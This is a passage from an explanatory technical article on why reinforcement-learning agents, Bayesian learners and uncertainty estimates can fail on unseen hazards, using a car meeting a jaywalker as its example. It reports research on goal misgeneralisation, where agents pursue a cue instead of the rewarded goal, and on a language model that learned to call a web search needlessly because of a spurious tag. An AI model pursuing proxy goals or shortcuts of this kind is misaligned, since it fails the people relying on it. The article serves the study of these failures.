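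If the value at red is −20 instead of −1, the same rule gives about −10.7 and the car brakes. In general, the rule's estimate for the jaywalker is two thirds of the sum of the two training values, so the value with the larger magnitude determines whether the car brakes. The calculation doesn't include the true danger of driving at a pedestrian on green.

How the designer encodes the features also matters. With a red value of −5 and a green light recorded as 1, the advantage is about −0.7 and the car brakes for the jaywalker. Recording the green light as 10 gives the car the same information, but a small weight on the light now has a large effect. The smallest-weight solution therefore assigns more of the credit to the light, the advantage rises to about +1.5, and the car speeds up.

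The car could learn to separate the two cues without meeting a jaywalker. A red light with no pedestrian would provide a third equation, because the advantage of speeding up there is w₀. If the reward penalises only collisions, that advantage might also be +4. Then w_g = 0 and w_p = −5, so speeding up towards the jaywalker has an estimated advantage of −1 and the car brakes. But if the reward also penalises running a red light, the advantage at a red light might be −1 with or without a pedestrian. The car would then learn w_p = 0 and speed up towards the jaywalker, with an estimated advantage of +4.

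Adding a feature for the combination "green and pedestrian" would not help, because the feature would be 0 throughout training and gradient descent would never change its weight. A lookup table is the extreme case, with a separate feature for every state.

### Cues that went along with reward

Deep networks learn their own features, and these can also depend on whatever accompanied the reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent dodges obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something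 other than the reward.

The agents used PPO, which learns a policy directly, aided by a "critic" that estimates how good each state is. Although PPO is not Q-learning, its critic is a learned value function, so the critic's errors are relevant. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin had no discernible effect on them.

In another test, the agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Following colour or shape would have earned the same reward in training, so the preference for colour came from the network and its training method, much as the coding of the light decided the outcome in the linear example.

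A little variety in training can help a lot. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that training with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in it. Another agent, described in *CoinRun* (2023), learned the right goal by continuing to train on the changed levels without any reward there. To learn this way, a car would first have to meet jaywalkers while it could still learn safely.

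Having 2 percent of training levels separate the right goal from the wrong one isn't always enough for an agent to learn the right one. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three gridworlds, including one where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner. In two of them, standard training kept producing the wrong goal until about 10 percent of levels separated it from the right one. In the third, 1 percent was enough.

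They also proved why rare exceptions may have little effect. Real training stops somewhat short of the best possible average score, and if the exceptions are rare enough, an agent can get all of them wrong and still be within that shortfall. If a car meets a jaywalker in one run out of 1,000 and hits every one, the 25-point penalty lowers its average score by only 0.025 points per run.

One remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score on that level. A car that hits jaywalkers has high regret in those runs, so the trainer would show it more runs like those. The strongest version, which calculated the best possible score exactly, worked in all three gridworlds even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished between the goals. Versions that used estimated scores sometimes failed, and one did worse than standard training in the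 most complex gridworld. The trainer also needs a simulator that can produce the hazard.

Deep Q-networks show the same reliance on convenient cues. In the Atari game Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its height reveals where the ball is. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) recount that agents learned to watch the paddle and played worse when researchers hid it or changed its behaviour. Maps of the pixels that influenced the agents' decisions had also highlighted the ball, so the agents seemed to be playing properly, and the shortcut was discovered only when researchers changed the game.

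Blüml and colleagues then tested DQN and several other methods on about 30 variations of 17 games. Most of the variations made the game easier, for example by stopping all the cars on a road the player has to cross. Every method's overall score fell significantly, while people adapted far better. IMPALA, an agent with a more elaborate network, still scored above the human level on average. Changing the network design helped more than changing the learning algorithm.

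More recent work on language models suggests that such shortcuts can strengthen as an agent becomes more competent. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model that could search the web or run code. During training, they added an irrelevant tag to factual questions, which usually called for a search. When they later added the tag to school maths problems, the share of problems on which the model searched the web rose from 0.9 to 40.1 percent. They found no comparable effect in the reverse experiment, where they tagged maths questions that called for code. The model had improved steadily at the factual questions but hardly at all at the maths, so it may not have formed a strong habit of running code that the tag could trigger.

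The tag's meaning also mattered. When Yang and colleagues put tags that suggested programming on the factual questions, searches on tagged maths problems rose by at most 3.5 percentage points. They removed the original effect by having a second model judge each tool call and subtracting 0.5 points for every unnecessary one. The original reward had given full credit for a correct final answer even if the model had searched needlessly, so it did little to discourage needless searches.

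### Confusing causes with companions

A misleading cue can also be a consequence of the agent's own behaviour. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by copying an expert. A dashboard light comes on whenever the expert brakes. The network can match the expert's braking by relying on this light instead of the road, but it then fails to brake when it drives by itself.

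They support the point with earlier results from a driving simulator. A network that also received the car's recent path predicted the expert's choices better than one without it, but averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other network. Results varied widely between runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but their own tests on other control tasks showed the same pattern.

This problem is less severe for a Q-learner, which tries actions for itself. It will sometimes speed up while the brake light is on and discover that the light doesn't stop the car. But exploration can't separate the traffic light from the pedestrians, because the car controls neither. It will never see a pedestrian at a green light unless the simulator puts one there, however many random actions it takes.

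De Haan and colleagues' remedy has the same limit. They train one network to act on many subsets of the cues, then find the right subset by asking the expert or by comparing the reward each one earns. If a pedestrian crosses at every red light and never at a green one, a policy that responds only to the light earns the same reward as one that responds only to pedestrians, so comparing rewards can't show which cue is the right one.

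Counterexamples in the data make the task much easier. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that learned from demonstrations to pull a book from a shelf in one of two ways. Each way mostly appeared with a particular background colour. A method that identified the demonstrations behind the failures and rebalanced the data reached 84 percent success. This was possible because the colour and the movement did not always go together. The car's training data has no examples of pedestrians on green, so the method would have no counterexamples to give more weight to.

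### What networks do far from their data

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The output of such a network consists of straight pieces joined at bends, and it continues in a straight line beyond the last bend. Suppose a network was trained only on roads under 100 metres long, and its predicted advantage of speeding up rises by 0.1 for each metre of clear road. If there are no further bends, it will predict an advantage of about 1,000 for ten kilometres of clear road.

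*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved a related result for classifiers, which assign inputs to categories. Under a mild condition, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number pushes the network's confidence in one category towards 100 percent, because the differences between its outputs keep growing and a classifier converts large differences into near certainty. Also training the networks to give low-confidence answers on images of noise reduced the problem.

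The theorem assumes inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to camera images, whose pixel values have a maximum. It is also of little use for the jaywalker case, because the light and the pedestrian both take familiar values and only the combination is new.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports nearly the opposite behaviour with images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, for example through added noise, predictions often moved towards a constant close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. Unfamiliar inputs tended to produce weaker signals inside the network, so the output depended mostly on terms that don't vary with the input. The two findings are compatible because Hein and colleagues scaled inputs up without limit, while Kang and colleagues tested realistic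 inputs of bounded size.

A constant guess, which ignores the input, can be cautious. In one task, a network earned 1 point for naming the right category out of ten, lost 4 for naming a wrong one and got 0 for declining to answer. Without seeing the image, naming any category earns −3.5 on average, so declining is the best choice. A network trained to predict these rewards declined more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier almost never declined, because declining was never the right answer in its training data.

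The car's constant guess depends on how often it met each situation. If it met equal numbers of green and red lights, with advantages of +4 at green and −20 at red, the average is −8 and the car brakes. If 90 percent of the lights were green, the average is +1.6 and it speeds up. Kang and colleagues left Q-learning for future work, so it is not yet known whether its values behave this way. A clear image of a familiar-looking pedestrian beside a familiar green light might also produce strong signals inside the network, and then the prediction wouldn't move towards the constant.

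### Picking the highest of several guesses

Q-learning tends to overestimate values even in familiar states. Suppose three actions are all worth 0, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The highest estimate is −1 only if all three are too low, which happens one time in eight, and otherwise it is +1. Its average is 0.75, even though each estimate is correct on average. Q-learning uses this maximum in its update target, so with γ = 0.9 the target for the preceding state is about 0.68 too high on average.

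According to *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), Thrun and Schwartz first identified this bias in lookup tables, and it may build up in networks as each estimate feeds into the next. *ADDQ* (2025) proves that the bias has a minimum size in a simple task and shows that it grows with the number of actions and the randomness of the rewards.

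The usual remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates. One selects the action and the other supplies its value, so a chance overestimate in the first doesn't automatically inflate that value. Double DQN, the common version for deep networks, is only a partial remedy according to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025). Even the original version with two tables kept a small positive bias in a textbook example tested in *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025).

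These remedies correct the training targets, and no training target includes the jaywalker's state. The bias still affects the car's choice at the crossing, since the action with the highest estimate is likely to be overrated. But if the errors are equally large for all three actions, they are as likely to favour braking as speeding up. Maximisation can explain why the chosen action's value is too high, but the preference for speeding up must have another source, such as the association with green.

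### Actions that nobody tried

The bias gets worse when an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls the underlying problem extrapolation error. If drivers in the recordings always brake for a pedestrian at a red light, the network has no data on speeding up there, but it still outputs a value for it. If that value is 12 and the value of braking is 5, the maximum is 12, and the error spreads to earlier states. The agent can't correct the estimate by speeding up and receiving the penalty, as it would if it could drive.

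One experiment used a simulated hopping robot and DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for continuous movements. Two agents trained at the same time on identical data, but only one controlled the robot that produced it. The other did much worse in every trial. Even with a million steps recorded from an expert, the agent soon came to prefer actions the expert hadn't taken, and its value estimates grew out of control. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar weakness in Atari games, where existing algorithms trained on recorded data did worse than a DQN that gathered its own experience.

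Fujimoto and colleagues address this by having the algorithm consider only actions similar to those in the recordings. A version for discrete actions outperformed the earlier algorithms in the Atari comparison. This restriction protects against untried actions in familiar states. Wibowo and colleagues class that as a problem of data coverage, since the environment may not have changed.

The jaywalker creates a new state, so every action in it is untried. A network that predicts which actions the recordings would contain must also generalise to this state, and after thousands of green lights it would probably predict speeding up. Misleading cues and the behaviour of networks far from their data are also problems of new states. The maximisation bias can arise wherever value estimates are noisy, even for familiar actions in familiar states.

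### A margin the reward never asked for

An agent can also fail when its values are right for everything it met in training. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target behind two pillars with a radius of 30 millimetres. The reward included a penalty for touching a pillar and a small penalty for every step. Passing 1 millimetre from a pillar was therefore penalised no more than passing 50 millimetres away, and the shorter path had a smaller total step penalty. The trained arm passed the pillars with an average minimum clearance of only 9.6 millimetres.

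Hao then enlarged the pillars without retraining. The share of runs that reached the target without a collision fell steeply, except for arms trained with an extra penalty for coming within 80 millimetres of a pillar.

| Pillar radius | Safe success, contact penalty only | Safe success, extra penalty for closeness |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mm (training) | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| 35 mm | 69.3% | 94.3% |
| 40 mm | 32.9% | 94.3% |
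| 55 mm | 9.5% | 89.4% |

The arm didn't observe the pillars in these tests, so it followed the same path whatever their size. The car has a similar problem with the fallen tree, which its state can't represent. But when Hao retrained the arm with the pillars' positions and its distance from their surfaces as inputs, the version without the extra penalty still collided in 83 percent of runs with the largest pillars.

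The result held for PPO and also for SAC and TD3, two methods that learn action values. TD3 takes the lower of two value estimates to counter the maximisation bias, yet its safe success rate without the extra penalty fell from 100 to 5.1 percent.

In the linear example, a harsher value at red was enough to make the car brake, but here a harsher penalty helped much less. Multiplying the contact penalty by 25 left the safe success rate at the largest size at 8.8 percent, and multiplying it by 50 raised the rate to only 18 percent. A contact penalty of any size is still zero at a clearance of 1 millimetre, so it does little to move the arm further away once the arm has learned to avoid touching the pillar. The extra penalty increased the average clearance to 47.9 millimetres but made the path about 19 percent longer.

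The decline was steep partly because the simulation, unusually, let the arm pass through a pillar and still reach the target, losing only 0.2 points per step at the standard setting. The extra penalty taught the arm to keep a fixed margin, not to judge an obstacle's size, so collisions began to reappear at the largest sizes. Hao didn't test the obvious alternative of varying the pillars' size during training.

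## Why can a Bayesian learner drive into the same hazard?

Unlike a basic Q-learner, a Bayesian learner represents its uncertainty about an untested situation, but it can still drive at the jaywalker. Where the car has no data, its estimate of the crash risk comes from its prior, and the rule that picks the action may not account for how uncertain that estimate is.

### One crossing, three sets of beliefs

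Suppose the car meets a pedestrian at a green light and can either cross at once or wait. Crossing earns 20 points if it is safe and loses 25 if it ends in a crash. Waiting always earns 15, because the car arrives later. If the probability of a crash is p, crossing earns on average

20(1 − p) − 25p = 20 − 45p

This is more than 15 when p is below 1/9, or about 11 percent, so a car that maximises expected reward crosses whenever its estimate of p is below 1/9.

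In training, the car crossed safely on green 1,000 times, always on a clear road. What it infers from this about the jaywalker depends on how the designer set up its beliefs. One design pools all green lights, so the car learns a single crash probability for them. It starts from Beta(1, 1), where the first parameter counts crashes and the second counts safe crossings, and ends at Beta(1, 1001). Its estimate is about 0.001, so it crosses. Another design treats a pedestrian on green as a separate case. The car has no data on that case, so its estimate stays at the prior mean of 0.5. Crossing then has an expected reward of −2.5, so the car waits.

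Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, give a general formula for how priors and data combine in such models. With n observations and a prior whose counts add up to c,

estimate = [n / (n + c)] × observed frequency + [c / (n + c)] × prior estimate

In the pooled design, the prior has a weight of 2/1002, or 0.2 percent. In the separate design, n is 0, so the prior has a weight of 1, like a starting value in a Q-learner's table.

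The two designs differ only in what they predict when a pedestrian is present, so both assign the same probability to 1,000 safe crossings on clear roads, and the training data can't show which is right. A car that initially assigns pooling a probability of 80 percent therefore still assigns it 80 percent after training. Its estimate for the jaywalker is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.10, and it crosses. If it had started at 75 percent, the estimate would be about 0.13 and it would wait.

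A car can also cross when its own belief leaves the risk uncertain. Suppose its belief about the separate case is Beta(1, 19), which it would reach from a uniform prior after 18 safe crossings in front of pedestrians. The mean risk is 0.05, so the car crosses, even though it assigns an 11 percent probability to the risk being above 1/9, where waiting would be better. A belief of Beta(50, 950) has the same mean and almost no probability above 1/9, but the car makes the same choice because the expected reward depends only on the mean.

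Under Thompson sampling, the car draws a value of p from its distribution and crosses if the draw is below 1/9.

| Belief about crossing now | Mean crash probability | Expected reward for crossing | Choice by expected reward | Share of Thompson draws that cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, Beta(1, 1001) | 0.001 | 19.96 | Cross | Practically all |
| Separate, Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | −2.5 | Wait | 11% |
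| Separate, Beta(1, 19) | 0.05 | 17.75 | Cross | 89% |

Thompson sampling responds to the spread of the distribution, but this doesn't make it consistently more cautious. With the even prior, it sometimes crosses when a car that maximises expected reward would always wait. Either the grouping of experience or the decision rule could explain why the Bayesian car that Hashash and colleagues tested succeeded in only 5 percent of runs.

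### What a correct prior guarantees

A Bayes-optimal policy has the highest return averaged over the worlds the car might be in, weighted by their posterior probabilities. If the car's world really is drawn at random from the distribution the designer used as the prior, the posterior after training gives the correct probability of each world, so no other policy has a higher expected return at test time.

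Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, used this result to argue that acting well in unfamiliar settings is a problem of epistemic uncertainty. Even when an agent can observe everything around it, limited training leaves it uncertain which of several worlds it is in, so it should act as if part of the state were hidden.

Their example is a robot that feeds otters in zoos it has never visited. It can find the right enclosure by reading a map or by looking through the windows. Looking through the windows works 95 percent of the time. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map correctly, so using the map earns more reward. If it misreads more than 5 percent of the maps in new zoos, looking through the windows would be better, but a robot that maximises its training reward won't learn to do that.

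One experiment showed the problem with a DQN that had to name the item of clothing in a picture. It could keep guessing, but lost a point for each wrong answer. When its first guess about a new picture was wrong, it kept giving the same answer. Two variants with the same training score did better. One guessed at random after a mistake, and the other tried answers from most to least likely, which is the Bayes-optimal policy when the label is uncertain.

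Ghosh and colleagues also built a practical approximation called LEEP. It trains four policies on different random resamples of the training levels and penalises each one for differing from a combined policy. With 200 training levels in each of four video games, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels in three games and about the same in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training until it was below the untrained policy's, but LEEP avoided this decline.

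These results support the Bayesian view of generalisation, but the new levels came from the same generator as the training levels. If no training level contains a jaywalker, resampling those levels can't add one, so none of LEEP's four policies would encounter one in training.

### Hazards that the prior leaves out

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, so a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero.

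Suppose the car considers two hypotheses about pedestrians on green. Under the first, they almost always get out of the way, and crossing has a crash probability of 0.001. Under the second, they don't, and the crash probability is 0.9. If the car gives the second hypothesis a prior probability of one in a million, a crash multiplies its odds by 900, to about 0.0009. The car's overall estimate of the crash probability is still 0.0018, so it crosses again. A second crash raises the odds to 0.81 and the estimate to about 0.40, and now the car waits. If the second hypothesis had a prior probability of zero, the estimate would stay at 0.001 after any number of crashes.

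A designer can also build a model in which pedestrians never appear on green. If the car then sees a jaywalker, that observation has probability zero under every hypothesis, and Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero. The car's next action depends on how its programmer handled that error.

A prior can also include the hazard but give it far too low a probability. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026) considers an agent that trains on environments drawn from one prior and then, with its learning frozen, meets environments drawn from another. The agent behaves the same way in each environment as before, so its overall success rate changes only because the mix of environments changes. Suppose a car succeeds in every world except those with jaywalkers. If one in 1,000 of its training worlds has jaywalkers, it succeeds in 99.9 percent of the training worlds. If one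 in five of the worlds it meets after training has jaywalkers, it succeeds in only 80 percent of those.

### Wrong beliefs that experience does not correct

When data arrive regardless of what the agent does, a wrong prior matters less as they accumulate. But a car's actions determine which of its beliefs it tests, so more data may not correct a wrong prior.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied AIXI, a theoretical agent whose prior gives some probability to every environment that a computer could simulate, so it rules out no computable hazard. They constructed a "dogmatic" prior under which any departure from a chosen policy probably leads to zero reward forever. As long as the agent follows that policy, it observes exactly what it would observe if the threat did not exist, so its belief in the threat never changes.

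Rewards in the proof lie between 0 and 1. If the agent gives the threat a probability of 10/11, its expected reward for departing from the policy is at most 1/11, so it keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. A car with such a prior about braking on green might never brake there, and so never discover that braking is safe. It would brake only if it expected almost no reward from driving on, and at the crossing it would have to foresee the crash to expect that.

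Extra exploration can help an agent escape such beliefs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as a remedy, but *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) notes that Thompson sampling can be highly sensitive to the prior. If the prior assigns too low a probability to the best action being best, the agent seldom tries that action, and in the worst case its average loss per step never disappears.

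Ma and Lee found another trap, in an agent that their own algorithm rewards for trying uncertain actions. The agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, each with a fixed but unknown probability of success. It scores each action as

(1 − u) × estimated reward + u × uncertainty

Here u is 1 before any trial and falls with experience. The uncertainty is the variance of the agent's belief. With a prior of Beta(10, 10), both actions start with a score of 0.012. Suppose the agent tries the worse action first and fails. Its estimate of that action's success rate is still almost a half, and the estimate now has a weight of about 5 percent, which raises the action's score to 0.033. The untried action still has a score of 0.012, so the agent repeats the worse one.

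They proved that, for some priors, this can continue forever with probability close to one half, which is the chance that the agent tries the worse action first. The result depends on how much weight the agent gives to uncertainty. They also proved that, for a broad class of priors, the same algorithm with a suitable weight learns at close to the best possible rate.

More data may not help at all if every model the agent considers is wrong. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, worked out what Thompson sampling does with two actions and two imperfect models. Suppose 40 percent of crossings in front of pedestrians end in a crash, so that crossing earns 2 points on average, and the car considers the following models:

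| | Average reward for crossing | Average reward for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2 | 15 |
| Model A | 18 | 14 |
| Model B | 0 | 20 |

When the car favors model A, it crosses, but the results of crossing fit model B better. It then switches to model B and waits, but the results of waiting fit model A better, so it switches back. This cycle continues indefinitely, and the car keeps crashing even with unlimited data. Dai and colleagues call this pattern self-defeating.

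In the opposite, self-confirming case, the results of each action favour the model that recommends it. The car eventually settles on one model, partly by chance, and may end up always crossing. Learning works as hoped if the model that recommends the right action fits the results better whichever action the car takes.

### Priors over network weights

The priors in the crossing example describe something a designer can judge, such as how often pedestrians get out of the way. Bayesian deep Q-learning usually puts its prior on a network's weights instead. According to *Priors Matter* (Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025), it is nearly impossible to translate knowledge about the world into probabilities for individual weights. Designers mostly choose bell curves for convenience.

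In tests on small versions of Atari games, agents scored higher when researchers artificially narrowed the posterior, which made the agents more confident than Bayes' rule allows. If the prior and the model of the data were right, the unaltered posterior should have done best. A designer who tunes an agent for its training score may therefore remove some of the uncertainty that could have served as a warning at the crossing.

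Better priors raised the agents' scores on each game. Weights in trained networks included more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, and a prior that allowed for this improved scores with almost no extra computation. A prior fitted to networks trained on other tasks improved them further. The experiments did not test whether the agents became more cautious in new situations.

Bayesian Q-learning methods usually assume that the errors between value estimates and their training targets follow a bell curve. Van der Vaart and colleagues rejected this assumption in every environment they tested. They warn that a wrong assumption about these errors gives the agent misleading ranges for its values, even with unlimited data.

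At the crossing, with a 5 percent crash risk, the reward is −25 if the car crashes and 20 if it doesn't. A bell curve with the same mean and spread gives a result of −25 or worse a probability below one in 100,000. The average is still right, but any rule based specifically on bad outcomes would give the crash almost no weight.

### Exploration that seeks out the unknown

A car with a correct posterior can still crash because its decision rule considers only one possible world at a time. Suppose the pedestrian is equally likely to step left or right. Passing on the right earns 20 if the pedestrian steps left and loses 25 if the pedestrian steps right. Passing on the left has the opposite results. Waiting earns 15 either way.

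Each way of passing averages −2.5, so the car should wait, even though waiting is not the best action in either world. A car that knew which way the pedestrian would step could earn 20 by passing. Thompson sampling draws one world and takes the best action for it, so it always passes on one side or the other and hits the pedestrian half the time. Ghosh and colleagues proved that the Bayes-optimal action can be suboptimal in every world the agent considers possible, as waiting is here. They also point out that an agent has less reason to explore thoroughly in their setting, a single test run, than in a long learning process.

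A fully Bayes-optimal agent plans over how its beliefs will change. Fellows and colleagues point out that it therefore needs no separate rule for exploration. According to *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it tries an uncertain action when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by trying the action.

For the car with the even prior, crossing once has an expected score 17.5 points lower than waiting. If a single crossing revealed the exact crash probability, the car could make better choices at later crossings and gain about 0.28 points each time. It would need at least 63 later encounters to make up for the initial loss, and more in practice, because one crossing reveals far less. A car that expects few encounters should therefore wait.

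With enough encounters ahead, however, crossing as an experiment could become optimal if the only consequence of a crash is a 25-point penalty. This calculation assumes that the agent can recover from every mistake, an assumption Moldovan and Abbeel criticised. The prior and the planning can both be correct while the reward function fails to account for the fact that a crash may be irreversible.

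Rules that reward uncertainty directly can make an agent more reckless. In Ma and Lee's two-action example, u is 1 for an action the agent has never tried, so the estimated reward has no weight. Even a prior that predicted a bad outcome would not lower the action's score.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* studies agents, including a version of Thompson sampling, whose performance eventually approaches the best possible in every environment a computer could simulate. To overcome any wrong belief, these agents must keep trying everything, because some rewards and dangers may appear only after a rare sequence of actions. The paper proves that if destruction remains possible, they will with probability 1 either be destroyed or lose the ability to bring it about, which it counts as a form of incapacity.

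The main version of the theorem assumes that the agent can't reach a situation where its rewards stay almost perfect forever. It also concerns an agent that runs forever without restarts, so it doesn't predict what a car will do at one crossing. It does show that the guarantees conflict, because an agent that explores too little may keep a wrong prior forever, while one that explores enough to correct any prior eventually tries the fatal action too. The paper proposes leaving exploration to a mentor instead.

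### Counts that resist reversal

A Bayesian learner with a lot of past evidence is slow to notice that the world has changed. The car that pools all green lights has recorded 1,000 safe crossings. If pedestrians now step out at every green light and each crossing ends in a crash, its estimate of the crash risk passes 1/9 only after 125 crashes. A Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.5 and a value of 20 for crossing would lower that value to −2.5 after one crash and wait the next time.

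A designer can make the Bayesian car gradually forget old observations. If it multiplies its counts by 0.9 before adding each new observation, their total settles at about 10, and two crashes in a row are enough to make it wait. But the weight of a crash also halves after about seven more observations, so the car soon forgets dangers it rarely meets.

Sajid and colleagues measured this resistance in FrozenLake, a 3-by-3 gridworld. The agent starts in one corner and has up to 15 moves to reach a goal while avoiding a hole. Reaching the goal scores 100, so the average score is the percentage of episodes that succeed. The team ran each agent for 200 trials of 500 episodes. In one version the goal and the hole stayed in place, and in the other they swapped places at episodes 21, 121, 141, 251 and 451.

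| Agent | Average score, goal fixed | Average score, five swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10% random actions | 97.8 | 66.1 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.8 | 64.4 |
| Active inference | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Active inference with no preference for the goal | 50.0 | 50.2 |

The Bayesian learner was almost perfect with a fixed goal, but with the swaps it scored only 14 points more than an agent that had no preference between the goal and the hole. The 95 percent confidence intervals for its score and the Q-learner's overlap, so the experiment doesn't show that either was better overall.

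After the first swap, both learners' scores fell to zero, and they took about 40 episodes to recover. The Q-learner adapted fairly quickly to later swaps because it had to change only a few values. The Bayesian learner took longer each time as its counts grew. If a square has held the goal on 20 visits, a uniform prior becomes Beta(21, 1), and the learner needs 20 visits without finding the goal there to bring its estimate back to one half, or 100 such visits if the square had held the goal 100 times.

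The active inference agent recovered after a single episode because Sajid and colleagues had built the possibility of a swap into its model. The model contained two contexts, one for each arrangement of goal and hole, and one fall into the hole was enough for the agent to infer which applied. The Bayesian learner's model also limited the goal and the hole to those two squares, but the learner estimated how often each square gave a reward, as if that frequency were fixed. After a swap, its estimates still included the old observations, which favored the square that now held the hole.

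The large gap in scores therefore reflects the agents' different models of how the world can change, and doesn't show that active inference is better than Bayesian reinforcement learning in general. Sajid and colleagues make a similar concession about better-designed Bayesian learners. They did not test a change that the winning agent's model left out, such as moving the goal to a third square.

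## Do uncertainty estimates rise when the hazard is new?

An uncertainty estimate can warn the car about the jaywalker only if it is higher when the jaywalker appears than in ordinary driving. In experiments, these estimates often rise in unfamiliar conditions, but whether they do depends on how the designer computes them and on what has changed. They also rise when the change is harmless.

### Disagreement between networks

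The most common signal of uncertainty is disagreement within an ensemble of networks, measured as the variance of their value estimates for an action. If five networks all estimate 2, the variance is 0. If they estimate −4, −1, 2, 5 and 8, the mean is still 2 but the variance is 18.

Networks that have learned the same outcomes well will make similar predictions about them. For outcomes they have not learned well, their predictions differ only if something makes the networks generalise differently. Designers usually give each network different random starting weights and a different sample of the data, but this may not be enough to make them generalise differently.

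For example, training fixed the three-weight car's advantage of speeding up at +4 on a clear green road and −1 at a red light with a pedestrian. Gradient descent from zero weights then gave +2 for the jaywalker. If each member of an ensemble starts instead from small random weights with a standard deviation of 0.1, their estimates for the jaywalker still average 2, with a standard deviation of only about 0.06. Every member would speed up, and the variance would be close to zero. The estimates are similar because the members share a learning method, even though none of them has any data on jaywalkers. Training each member on a different sample of the data wouldn't help, because every sample contains the same two situations.

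*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proposed a remedy, the "prior" in BootDQN+Prior. Each ensemble member gets a second network with random weights that never change. The member's answer is the sum of this fixed network and a trainable one, and training adjusts the trainable part until the sum fits the data. Suppose the fixed part is 3 − 3 × green for one member of the car's ensemble and 3 × green + 3 × pedestrian for another.

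| Situation | Fixed part, member 1 | Fixed part, member 2 | Trained sum, member 1 | Trained sum, member 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, clear road | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Red, pedestrian | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Green, pedestrian | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 |

Both members fit the training data exactly, but their estimates for the jaywalker now differ. The size of the difference depends on the scale of the fixed networks' weights, which the designer chooses. If those weights have a standard deviation of 3, the jaywalker estimates have a standard deviation of about 1.7. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the estimates is 0.06 again.

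Osband and colleagues proved that, for linear models with Gaussian noise, a version of this method that also adds noise to the data draws exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, but this guarantee does not extend to deep networks. The method was designed for exploration, so in its original use the agent seeks out situations where the signal is high.

### Dropout and prediction error

Dropout needs only one network. The program switches off a random selection of the network's units, computes the output, repeats this several times and uses the variance of the results as its uncertainty estimate. Osband and colleagues proved that, with a fixed dropout rate, copying every training example a thousand times leaves this variance unchanged, so it doesn't show whether the program has had an experience once or a thousand times.

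They also warn against confusing epistemic uncertainty with the output of distributional reinforcement learning, which learns the whole distribution of returns instead of only their average. After many flips of a fair coin, such a method still predicts an even split between heads and tails, because that spread is aleatoric and doesn't shrink with more data. The same flips narrow a Bayesian learner's belief about the frequency of heads towards 0.5, which reduces its epistemic uncertainty.

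Another signal is the prediction error of a learned world model, the gap between the next state it predicted and the one the agent observes. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested one such detector, PEDM, in *OOD-RL-Bench*. PEDM draws several predictions from each of several networks and uses the smallest squared error as its score, so the score is high only if every prediction was far from the observed state. The surprise signal in the jaywalker experiment works similarly.

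An ensemble's disagreement about an action can be measured before the agent takes it, but prediction error can be measured only after the next observation. If a road is icy but looks dry, the error appears only after the car brakes and fails to slow down. If a pedestrian steps out, the error can rise before a collision because the model may have failed to predict the pedestrian's movement.

### Tests in a gridworld and on robots

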